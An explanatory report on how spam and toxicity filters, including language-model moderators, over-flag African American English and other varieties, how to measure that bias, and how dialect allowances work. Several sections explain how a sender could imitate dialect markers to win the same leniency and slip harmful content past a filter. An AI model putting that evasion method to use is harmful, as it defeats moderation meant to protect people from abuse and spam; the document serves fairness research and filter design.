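# Exploiting dialect allowances in content and spam filters

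## How filters score text, and why unusual spelling counts against it

A content filter is a program that scores messages for spam, abuse or other harm and acts on those that score too high. Mail services use filters to move spam out of the inbox. News sites and social platforms use them to hide comments, warn the people who posted them, or send comments to a human moderator. Every filter flags some harmless messages by mistake, and researchers have found that this happens more often with some kinds of writing, including African American English.

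Designers can respond with a dialect allowance, which is any adjustment that makes a filter less likely to flag dialect writing. But someone with a harmful message can imitate the dialect by adding its features to the text, and get the same leniency as a real speaker. How much an imitator gains, and whether a filter can be fair to speakers while still resisting imitators, depends on how the filter scores text.

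### Counting words

The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, built a filter out of little more than word counts. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, counted how often each word occurred in each pile, and turned the two counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

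$$S = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The result, S, is the harm score the filter gives the message, and a higher score means the message is more likely to break the rules. In terms of odds, a word with probability 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 99, and a word with probability 0.05 divides them by 19. In one borderline spam that Graham printed, "madam" and "promotion" (0.99 each) raised the score, "shortest" and "sorry" (both under 0.1) lowered it, and the result was 0.9027.

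This method has no rule about correct spelling and treats a variant spelling as a separate word with its own counts. Those counts can differ greatly from those of the plain form. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham let the filter keep capitals and punctuation, and "free" in the body of a message had a spam probability of about 0.65, while the same word with two exclamation marks had 0.9999. Spammers' deliberate misspellings also get high spam probabilities once the filter has processed enough of them.

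Graham gave a word that the filter had never seen a spam probability of 0.4, slightly on the innocent side, because he reasoned that spam vocabulary tends to be familiar. An unusual spelling therefore counts against a message only when the filter has seen it often enough to score it, and mostly in spam. Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* describes how other developers later refined the treatment of rare words.

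### Thresholds and two kinds of mistake

The operator sets a threshold, the harm score above which the filter acts. Graham's was 0.9. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, older documentation for a commenting system that news sites could install, gives a default of 0.8. The system warns a commenter whose text scores higher and lets them revise it. If the revision still scores too high, a moderator decides.

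Scores from different products do not always measure the same thing. *Score definitions*, AWS's documentation for its content filters, explains that their score measures how strongly a message matches a harm category, not how certain the model is. A threshold of 0.8 may therefore mean something different on another product.

Two rates describe how well a filter does at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and the evasion rate is the share of harmful messages that it lets through. Graham reported that a rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, which is an evasion rate of 20.3%, and had a false positive rate of 1.2%. His word-counting filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no ordinary mail, although he trained and tested it on mail from his own mailbox.

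Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the evasion rate, so where to set it depends on how bad one judges each error to be. Graham thought that for most users, losing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as getting a spam in the inbox.

### Trained classifiers and written policies

Most toxicity filters of the past decade have learned from labelled examples. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that takes in the raw bytes of a comment, groups them into blocks of one to four bytes, and passes the blocks through a neural network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1.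 The network trained first on billions of unlabelled comments and web pages, then on 38 million records, mostly in English, that human annotators had labelled for toxicity.

A neural network has no table of word probabilities to inspect. Training adjusts the network until its scores match the annotators' labels as closely as possible, so any spelling that tended to appear in text labeled toxic will raise the score, whatever the reason for the association. The labels themselves are contested, with raters in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) disagreeing in some respect on 85% of the comments.

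Perspective is on its way out: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Platforms are moving towards language models that take a written policy as part of their input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the arrangement in a line. The operator joins an instruction I, a policy P and the content C into one prompt q, and the model estimates

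$$P_\theta(y = 1 \mid q), \quad q = \text{concat}(I, P, C)$$

where y = 1 means that the content violates the policy. ShieldGemma, Google's model of this type, compares the probability of answering "Yes" with that of answering "No" and flags the message if "Yes" comes out above 0.5.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that annotators for a conventional classifier apply the policy when they label examples, and the classifier has to infer the policy from those labels. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-driven model, an operator can rewrite the policy, for instance to add a dialect allowance, and run the new version the same day. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria, and a few examples near the boundary. It also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person, particularly where regional or language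 differences are involved.

Older classifiers are still in use. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-driven model, which is also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the larger model examines. In this setup, an allowance in the written policy can protect only the dialect messages that the first stage passes along for review, and it has no effect on harmful messages that the first stage misses.

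### Dialect is not error

A dialect is a variety of a language that a regional or social group shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Filter researchers have most often studied African American English (AAE), a dialect that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Its speakers move along a range from strongly vernacular to close to standard English.

In AAE, the uninflected "be" in "she be singing" marks a habit. The sentence means that she sings regularly, whether or not she is singing now. Standard English has no verb form reserved for that meaning, so a reader who doesn't know AAE may take the sentence for a botched "she is singing". But an error is a departure from the rules of the variety a person is trying to use, and "she be singing" follows the rules of AAE. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), written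 after a California school board had decided to take the variety into account in teaching, describes AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

Code-switching is moving between languages or varieties within a conversation or a sentence, as in "Voy tarde, start without me". Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English, is common enough that Perspective lists it as a separate language. Lees and colleagues argue that filters built for a single language cannot handle code-switching, since part of the sentence is in a language they weren't built for.

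Non-standard spelling overlaps with both. Some of it follows pronunciation ("talkin", "gonna"), some saves time ("tmrw"), and some adds emphasis ("sooo good"). Unlike "teh", which a writer would correct on noticing it, "talkin" is probably deliberate. A dialect marker is any word, spelling or construction that signals a dialect. A dialect detector is a model that estimates which dialect a message is in from the text alone.

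### One spelling, two populations

Suppose a spelling appears in 8% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail. Finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by 8. If a group of writers uses the spelling habitually, so that it appears in 6% of their ordinary mail and still in 8% of spam, the multiplier falls to 8/6, or about 1.3, and the spelling is only weak evidence of spam.

These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. The table starts from a message with a 20% chance of being spam (odds of 1 to 4).

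| | Writers in general | Writers who use the spelling habitually |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spam with the spelling | 8% | 8% |
| Share of ordinary mail with the spelling | 1% | 6% |
| Multiplier on the odds of spam | 8 | about 1.3 |
| Chance of spam after one such spelling | 67% | 25% |
| Chance of spam after three, counted as independent | 99% | 37% |

The last row matters because someone who writes one dialect marker will often write several, so the second and third add much less information than the first. A word-counting filter like Graham's multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, so a harmless message can score above a threshold of 0.9 just because its writer uses dialect.

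Training a filter on everybody's mail at once does not fix this. If habitual users of the spelling send 5% of all ordinary mail, the spelling appears in 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25% of ordinary mail overall, and the multiplier is 6.4. That is close to the figure for writers in general but nearly five times too high for the habitual users it hurts. The pooled figure is correct on average, but habitual users send too small a share of the mail to shift it much, and more data in the same proportions would not change that.

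Graham's remedy was to give each user a separate table. He received many emails containing "Lisp", the name of a programming language, and none of them were spam, so the word became "effectively a kind of password for sending mail to me". He also expected separate tables to hinder spammers, since a message they had tuned to pass one user's filter would score differently in another's.

### Who can claim the correction

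A dialect allowance is like Graham's password, except that a whole population shares it and anyone can look it up. The right multiplier for a habitual user of the spelling is 1.3. But the filter usually has only the message, so it has to infer that the writer belongs in the second column of the table from the spelling itself and other markers like it. A spammer who adds those markers moves into the second column too, and each marker then multiplies the odds by 1.3 instead of 8. If the operator has also raised the threshold for dialect messages or subtracted something from their scores, the spammer's links and sales talk benefit from that as well.

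Graham's article includes an example of this mechanism. One spam that wasn't aimed at him got through his filter because it happened to be full of words from his ordinary mail, including his own name and the names of three programming languages. These outweighed words that counted as signs of spam, such as "guarantee" and "prices".

A written allowance can also lower scores for posts it was not meant to cover. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested filters on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the communities concerned had judged to be either derogatory or reclaimed (in friendly or proud use within the group). When the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory posts. The filter then agreed with the community's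 labels more often because it had previously flagged too much, but it was no better at telling the two kinds of post apart. The study tested reclaimed slurs rather than dialect, and the derogatory posts were not attempts at imitation.

### Allowances and coverage gaps

Harmful text in an unfamiliar variety can also get through because the filter may not be able to process the language. This coverage gap can exist without any leniency, and it can be large. In Graham's filter, if none of the fifteen words it picks appeared in the training mail, each has a probability of 0.4, and the combined score is 1/(1 + 1.5¹⁵), or about 0.002. A message in a language absent from the training mail would therefore pass, unless something in its headers raised the score.

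Current systems have gaps too. Perspective supports 18 languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation model from the chip-maker NVIDIA that covers 12. Language outside these lists may get scores that are unintentionally too low or too high.

An operator can switch off the allowance to test whether harmful dialect messages get through because of it or because of poor coverage. If the filter then catches the messages, the allowance was letting them through. If they still pass, the problem is coverage, and the remedy is training data or a better model. Making the filter stricter with dialect speakers would burden them without fixing that problem. A filter can have both problems, and a test that only counts how many harmful dialect messages get through can't distinguish them.

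### Equalised odds

Fairness needs a definition that a filter can pass or fail. The usual one comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Y = 1 mean that a message is harmful, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the filter flags it, and let A record the group, here 1 for dialect and 0 for standard English. The filter satisfies equalised odds if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

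This requires the groups to have equal false positive rates when y = 0 and equal detection rates, and therefore equal evasion rates, when y = 1.

The second half is easy to forget when the complaint is over-flagging. Suppose a filter flags 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 6% in AAE, and catches 90% of harmful messages in both (illustrative numbers again). An allowance lowers the 6% to 2%, but it also lowers the share of harmful AAE messages the filter catches to 75%. Harmless writers now get equal treatment, but the filter still fails equalised odds. People who receive abuse in AAE, many of whom will be AAE speakers themselves, have less protection than before.

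Hardt and colleagues also show how to repair a score that fails the test, by giving each group its own threshold, with some randomness where necessary. The repair requires A to be known when the filter makes its decision. A lender may have a record of an applicant's group, but a platform seldom knows what dialect its users speak, so in a filter A will usually be a dialect detector's guess, based on text that the sender controls. Equalised odds also depends only on how labels, groups and decisions are related in the data at hand, so a filter that satisfies it on last month's messages can stop satisfying it when senders change how they write.

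## Measuring whether a filter over-flags a dialect

To test a filter against equalised odds, an operator needs harmless and harmful messages in each variety of the language, and readers who can tell them apart. The operator runs all the messages through the filter at its normal operating threshold and compares the false positive rates and detection rates across varieties. A mistake at any step can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

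### Collecting and labelling the messages

The messages should come from people who write the variety. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) set out a protocol for such tests in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ask for messages that native speakers have written or checked, because machine-translated text shows only how a filter handles translations. They also want each harmful message paired with a similarly worded harmless one, such as the same reclaimed word in an insult and in a show of solidarity. Without these pairs, a filter can do well by reacting only to individual words. All three authors work for or advise a company that develops harm-detection systems, though they tested only public models on public data.

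Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the labels. If annotators misread a harmless AAE message as offensive, the evaluation will count a flag on that message as a correct detection rather than an error.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested how much annotators' ratings depend on what they know about a message. They collected ratings of 1,351 tweets from three groups of paid online workers, with five ratings per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat that as a hint about the writer's race. The third was told to consider the writer's likely race directly. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

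| What the annotators had | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues warn that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment varied the instructions rather than the workers' backgrounds, so it doesn't show how AAE speakers would have rated the same tweets.

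Annotators' backgrounds probably affect their labels too. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels from such annotators would distort both halves of the comparison by marking some harmless AAE messages as harmful and some abuse of Black people as harmless.

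This is why in-group readers, people who know the variety from their own community, should do the labelling. They won't agree on everything. In the French part of a public test set that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. An operator should therefore publish who the readers were and how often they disagreed.

### Comparing the rates

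A filter can have a low false positive rate because it treats a variety fairly or because it can't process the variety at all. Sabadin and colleagues encountered this problem with Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online. One of their filters was a list of offensive words whose Hindi entries were in Hindi script. It flagged none of the harmless messages, the best result among eleven languages, but it also missed every message in the hateful set, which expressed hate without slurs or profanity.

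More capable filters had a milder form of the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to moderate text. Both flagged a smaller share of harmless messages in romanised Hindi (23% and 20%) than in any other language, but they missed 72% and 77% of the hateful ones. False positive rates alone would have made romanised Hindi look like the best-treated language, even though the models handled it worst.

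Chance also produces gaps between varieties' measured error rates. Suppose a filter's true error rate is 10% for every variety, and a test uses 100 messages from each. The measured rates for two varieties will then differ by 3.4 percentage points on average, and the best and worst of ten by 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 messages per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one variety with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 messages per variety. The harmless and harmful sets must each be this large.

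### Sorting messages by dialect

Many studies start from millions of tweets by strangers, so they need a way to sort the tweets by dialect. Most of those described here use the detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from census data in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). An operator who collects messages from known speakers of a dialect doesn't need a detector.

Blodgett and colleagues took 59.2 million tweets sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. They matched each location to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people and looked up the shares of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets to get four numbers, π_u, for the average demographics of the places the user tweeted from.

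The model then learns four lists of word probabilities, one for each census category. It treats every message as a mixture of the four:

$$\theta_m \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u), \quad z_t \sim \theta_m, \quad w_t \sim \phi_{z_t}$$

Here θ_m is the mixture for message m. For each word position t, the model draws a category z_t from that mixture and then a word w_t from the category's list, φ. The constant α, which Blodgett and colleagues set to 10, controls how closely a message's mixture follows the user's neighbourhoods. Fitting the model estimates the mixtures and lists that best explain the words. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood gets a low AAE score if its words are more typical of another category. Once the lists exist, the detector can score a new message from its words alone.

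The results match what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the AAE category as outside it. Users whom the model placed firmly in that category used habitual "be" in their tweets about twelve times as often as comparable white-aligned users did.

The detector has several known faults:

- It looks at words one at a time and ignores their order. "She at the library studying" is good AAE, but it contains no word that would be unusual in standard English.
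- An early version with two categories put Spanish words in the AAE one. The four-category version moved them, with other foreign words, to the category for Asian residents.
- The AAE verb constructions that Blodgett and colleagues checked were most common in messages with an AAE score of 70% to 80%, and rarer above that. A stricter cut-off therefore does not guarantee stronger dialect. The highest-scoring messages also tended to be short.
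- The score reveals little about who is writing. In tweets from people who had stated their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE score and being African American.

These faults can distort a measured gap in either direction. Let a be the share of messages in the AAE sample that really are AAE, and s the share in the standard sample that really are standard. If the sorting mistakes have nothing to do with how the filter behaves, then

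$$\text{measured gap} = (a + s - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

If a filter has a false positive rate of 6% for AAE and 2% for standard English, and a = 0.8 and s = 0.95 (illustrative numbers), the measured rates will be 5.2% and 2.2%, so a gap of 4 percentage points shrinks to 3.

The dialect classifier's mistakes are often related to the filter's, because both tools depend on the words in a message. Blodgett and colleagues found respelled swear words among the terms most typical of their AAE category. A harmless AAE message containing such a word is more likely both to enter the AAE sample and to be wrongly flagged. AAE messages with fewer dialect features are more likely to be left out of the sample, so the measured gap describes heavily marked AAE and may overstate the gap for AAE speakers in general.

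An operator who uses language identification to discard "non-English" text before testing a filter will lose AAE messages disproportionately. Blodgett and colleagues ran langid.py, a popular language identification tool, and it classified 13.2% of tweets in their AAE sample as non-English, against 7.6% in the white-aligned sample. They read 300 of the tweets that langid.py and Twitter's own tool had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language.

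### The Twitter studies

The best-known measurements come from Sap and colleagues, who examined two collections of tweets widely used to train filters. In one, annotators had labelled 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive, or neither, and the "offensive" label had a correlation of 0.42 with the detector's AAE score. In the other, which had about 100,000 tweets, the "abusive" label had a correlation of 0.35 with that score.

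Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each collection. The one trained on the "offensive" labels had a false positive rate for that label of 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on white-aligned ones. For the "abusive" label in the other collection, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first network also missed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets but only 1.1% of those in AAE, so it failed both conditions of equalised odds.

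Later work, including a paper by Xia and colleagues, cites a false positive rate of up to 46% for AAE, which is probably this figure. It does not mean that the network flagged 46% of ordinary AAE messages. The collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, and annotators labelled 77% of its tweets offensive, so even the harmless ones are an unusual sample. The calculation also treats every tweet without the "offensive" label as a negative, so a hateful tweet that the network called merely offensive counts as a false positive. But if annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets offensive, the 46.3% leaves out those errors.

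The finding that AAE tweets were "up to two times more likely" to be labeled offensive comes from a separate test, in which Sap and colleagues ran the networks on Blodgett's much larger collection of tweets without harm labels. The networks assigned an average probability of being offensive of 38.7% to AAE tweets and 18.5% to white-aligned ones. For tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, the figures were 20.0% for African American writers and 13.5% for white writers, a ratio of about 1.5. These networks are older and simpler than current filters, so the results are best treated as historical.

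### Swear words and grammar

Filters could be reacting to AAE grammar or to words that AAE speakers use differently. In 2019 Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. The AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", got 95%, although AAE speakers understand it as non-toxic.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They trained new classifiers on the same two collections and ran them on 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 90%. One classifier labelled 28% of these tweets offensive. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning. The share that this classifier labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share that the other labelled hateful fell from 28% to 5%.

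For grammar, Harris and colleagues compiled a dictionary of phrases in four categories, such as habitual "be" and multiple negatives. In each category, between 25% and 29% of tweets were labeled "offensive", about the same share as in the whole collection. They concluded that swear words have a large effect on the label and these grammatical patterns have very little.

The result for swear words is stronger because it compares two versions of the same tweet. The reworded tweets were still far more likely to get the "offensive" label than the average tweet in the collection. Failed rewording may explain some of this, since in a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

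The grammar result is weaker. Every tweet in the collection was strongly AAE, so the test only compared AAE tweets with each other. If AAE grammar raised the scores of all these tweets, the comparison would miss much of the effect. Only 138 tweets matched the smallest category. Harris and colleagues also had no harm labels, so they measured the classifiers' flag rates, not their error rates.

### What a score gap can and cannot prove

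An audit of toxic-bert, a publicly available toxicity classifier, shows why the missing labels matter. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared the classifier's average scores on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets, sorted with Blodgett's dialect detector. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE, which the paper reports as 1.8 times higher than the 0.148 average for standard English. The average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher for AAE.

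The second ratio is large, but it compares 0.046 with 0.005, both far below any usual threshold, and a filter's users notice only the messages that cross the threshold. The median toxicity score for AAE was also only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled up the average. Ghimire also compared the share of tweets flagged at different thresholds, and it was higher for AAE at every threshold between the extremes. He called this share a false positive rate, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

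A filter can satisfy equalised odds and still flag a much larger share of one dialect's sample than of the other's. Suppose it flags 2% of harmless messages and 90% of harmful ones in both dialects (illustrative numbers again). Researchers collect messages in dialect A from everyday chat, where 5% are harmful, and messages in dialect B from arguments between rival football fans, where 15% are. The filter will flag 6.4% of the first sample and 15.2% of the second, even though it treats the two dialects the same.

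Sap and colleagues say their comparison assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that checking this assumption would take a deep understanding of each group's norms about profane and toxic speech. A raw gap in flag rates is a good reason to look further, but to show unfairness, researchers need either labels from readers competent in the dialect or messages that say the same thing in both dialects.

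### Paired tests of newer filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, created matched messages by having a language model rewrite each of 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful standard English prompts for image generators in five other varieties of English. NSFW-T is an open-source text classifier for such prompts. OpenAI's moderation API is a commercial service that scores text for several kinds of harm. In the table, the rates for the other varieties are the standard English rates plus the changes the paper reports.

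| Variety | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 76.1% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 69.4% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 73.2% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

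NSFW-T flags twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English. OpenAI's service does not over-flag AAE, but it catches slightly less harmful content in AAE than in standard English. A dialect allowance would address the problem with NSFW-T but could only make detection worse in OpenAI's service.

NSFW-T's errors also differ between dialects. For AAE, harmless and harmful prompts both score higher, by 0.14 and 0.13 on average, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. For Chicano English, harmless prompts rise by 0.23 and harmful ones by only 0.05, so the filter separates them less well. Both patterns look like over-flagging, but they may need different remedies.

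The prompts also add to Harris and colleagues' findings about swear words. In one example, rewriting a harmless description of a boy on a skateboard in AAE, without profanity, raised NSFW-T's score from 0.05 to 0.92. To check whether the filter was reacting to unfamiliar text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of the text had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. The typos matched to AAE changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by 0.03 points, while AAE itself changed it by 16.8. A plausible explanation is that a random typo rarely occurs twice, while a dialect spelling recurs often enough for a trained filter to learn an association with it.

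No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and Sabadin and colleagues warn against working without native speakers. Kim and colleagues translated the prompts back into standard English and found that their meaning and toxicity had hardly changed, but this can't show whether the dialect was natural. Prompts for image generators also differ from the messages people send each other.

Sabadin and colleagues recently tested moderators built on language models, though they compared languages rather than English dialects. They measured how often a model gives a hateful message a higher score than a harmless look-alike, which would happen half the time by chance. Averaged over nine of the eleven languages, the rate rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. A more capable model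 may therefore do little for the people the old one served worst. The test used these models outside their intended task, which is judging requests to a chatbot.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on AAE texts than on mainstream ones. Reward models don't moderate messages, so this is only indirect evidence about filters.

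### Spam, scams and phishing

A limited search found no direct measurement of whether spam, scam or phishing filters over-flag dialect speakers or second-language writers. Sabadin and colleagues looked for tests of scam detection that compare languages or pair scams with harmless look-alikes, and found none.

Some published figures are relevant but don't measure whether a filter over-flags a dialect. In one dataset that Sap and colleagues studied, annotators labeled AAE tweets as spam slightly less often than other tweets (a correlation of −0.10). But these are human labels, and a filter could still wrongly flag AAE tweets more often. *PhishLang* (2024), a paper on a phishing detector, reports that 42 of the detector's 112 false positives were malformed websites with "poorly structured text" and forms that asked for sensitive information. It doesn't report whether the writers' English contributed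 to these errors.

The closest measurement for second-language writing comes from a test of programs that try to detect AI-written text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test, taken from a Chinese forum. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Liang gives the detailed figures in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

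The two groups of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that comparisons between groups of writers mix up language proficiency with topic and personal style, and proposes comparing versions of the same document before and after professional editing. Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to the essays' limited vocabulary, which makes the next word easier to predict, as it often is in AI-written text. A word-counting spam filter doesn't measure predictability, so the 61% can't be used as an estimate for spam filters.

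The claim that spam filters over-flag dialect is therefore inferred from how word-counting filters like Graham's treat dialect spellings. How many legitimate messages the penalty pushes over the threshold depends on which spellings spammers use and how much the headers and the rest of the message offset it. To measure this, an operator would need ordinary mail from dialect speakers, including messages the filter has already moved to the spam folder.

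## Ways to make allowance for dialect, and what each one trusts

An operator who has measured a gap can try to close it by changing the training data, the training process, the written policy, the threshold, or what happens to a message after the filter flags it. Each adjustment relies on some signal that a message deserves leniency or that a training label is wrong. An outsider can exploit the allowance most easily when the sender supplies that signal.

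### A higher threshold for dialect messages

The simplest allowance leaves the classifier alone. A dialect detector examines each message alongside the filter, and the filter flags message x only if

$$s(x) > t + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[d(x) \ge c]$$

Here s(x) is the harm score, t is the ordinary threshold, and d(x) is the detector's estimated probability that the message is in the dialect. The bracketed term equals 1 when d(x) reaches a cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. Messages the detector counts as dialect therefore get a threshold higher by δ.

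This is the repair that Hardt and colleagues proposed, except that it uses the detector's prediction of a person's group instead of a known group. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of toxicity classifiers, lists several related methods, such as giving members of a disadvantaged group the favourable decision whenever the classifier is uncertain.

Some gaps need separate thresholds. In Ghimire's audit of toxic-bert, no common threshold, except at the extremes, would have made the flagged shares equal. For NSFW-T, a δ of about 0.14 would roughly cancel the rise in scores that Kim and colleagues measured for AAE. In Chicano English, however, mainly the harmless prompts scored higher, so a threshold high enough to protect them would let through more harmful prompts than in standard English.

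A limited search found no measurements of a separate dialect threshold in a toxicity filter. The nearest equivalent is a system by Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. A general classifier first checks each tweet. If it flags the tweet, Blodgett's detector estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. If that probability is at least 0.6, a second classifier makes the final decision. This classifier was trained on a large body of AAE tweets before it was trained to recognise toxicity. Because it only receives tweets that the general classifier has flagged, it can remove flags but not add them.

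On the larger of the two Twitter collections that Sap and colleagues examined, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, averaged over ten training runs. But the test set held only 117 AAE tweets, and annotators had labelled 17 of them harmless, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run.

A test for hate speech alone pooled several collections and had many more harmless AAE tweets. The false positive rate for AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system missed rose from 52.4% to 79.5%. For standard English, that share rose only from 53.4% to 54.9%. Halevy and colleagues put little weight on this test because all their classifiers did badly on it and the collections defined hate inconsistently. Even so, the system missed hateful tweets at nearly equal rates before the allowance, and afterward it missed far more of those that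 the detector took for AAE.

Halevy and colleagues also reviewed the 17 AAE tweets that their system got wrong in one run. They judged that five of the supposed misses were harmless tweets that annotators had mislabelled, so evasion rates measured against those labels overstate how much toxic content gets through. In three other misses, the detector had wrongly classified a toxic tweet as AAE. The general classifier had correctly flagged two of these, but the AAE classifier then let them through. Both tweets attacked Black people, a kind of abuse that Halevy and colleagues suspect was rare in the AAE training examples.

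One of those two tweets is full of exaggerated respellings that look like a parody of Black speech, although Halevy and colleagues don't discuss this. If it is a parody, an outsider's imitation of the dialect was treated leniently, though its writer probably wasn't trying to evade anything. With a cut-off of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the detector would have classified none of the three as AAE. But a stricter cut-off would also deny the second check to real speakers whose tweets contain fewer dialect markers.

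To benefit from either a separate threshold or a second classifier, an outsider has to raise d(x) by choosing words that the detector associates with the dialect.

### Training that hides dialect

Another approach is to try to stop the classifier from using dialect at all. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses three connected neural networks. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to predict whether it is in AAE.

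The encoder and classifier first train in the ordinary way. Training then alternates between two tasks. In one, the adversary learns to recognise AAE from the encoder's output. In the other, the encoder and classifier adjust to minimise

$$\alpha\,L(C(H(x)),\,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(D(H(x)),\,0.5)$$

where H is the encoder, C the classifier, D the adversary, y the correct label, and L a penalty for inaccurate predictions. The first term favours correct verdicts on abuse. The second is smallest when the adversary outputs 0.5, meaning that it can't tell the dialects apart. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect.

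The method needs a dialect detector only to label the training tweets, not to run the finished filter. Xia and colleagues trained the filter on each of the two Twitter collections, then tested it on harmless AAE tweets from the same collection and on 20,000 AAE tweets from Blodgett's collection, which they assumed to be harmless. The table gives the share of these tweets that the filter wrongly classified as abusive or offensive.

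| Training collection | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Dialect hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ("abusive" labels) | Same collection | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Larger ("abusive" labels) | Blodgett's | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Smaller ("offensive" labels) | Same collection | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Smaller ("offensive" labels) | Blodgett's | 23.7% | 24.3% |

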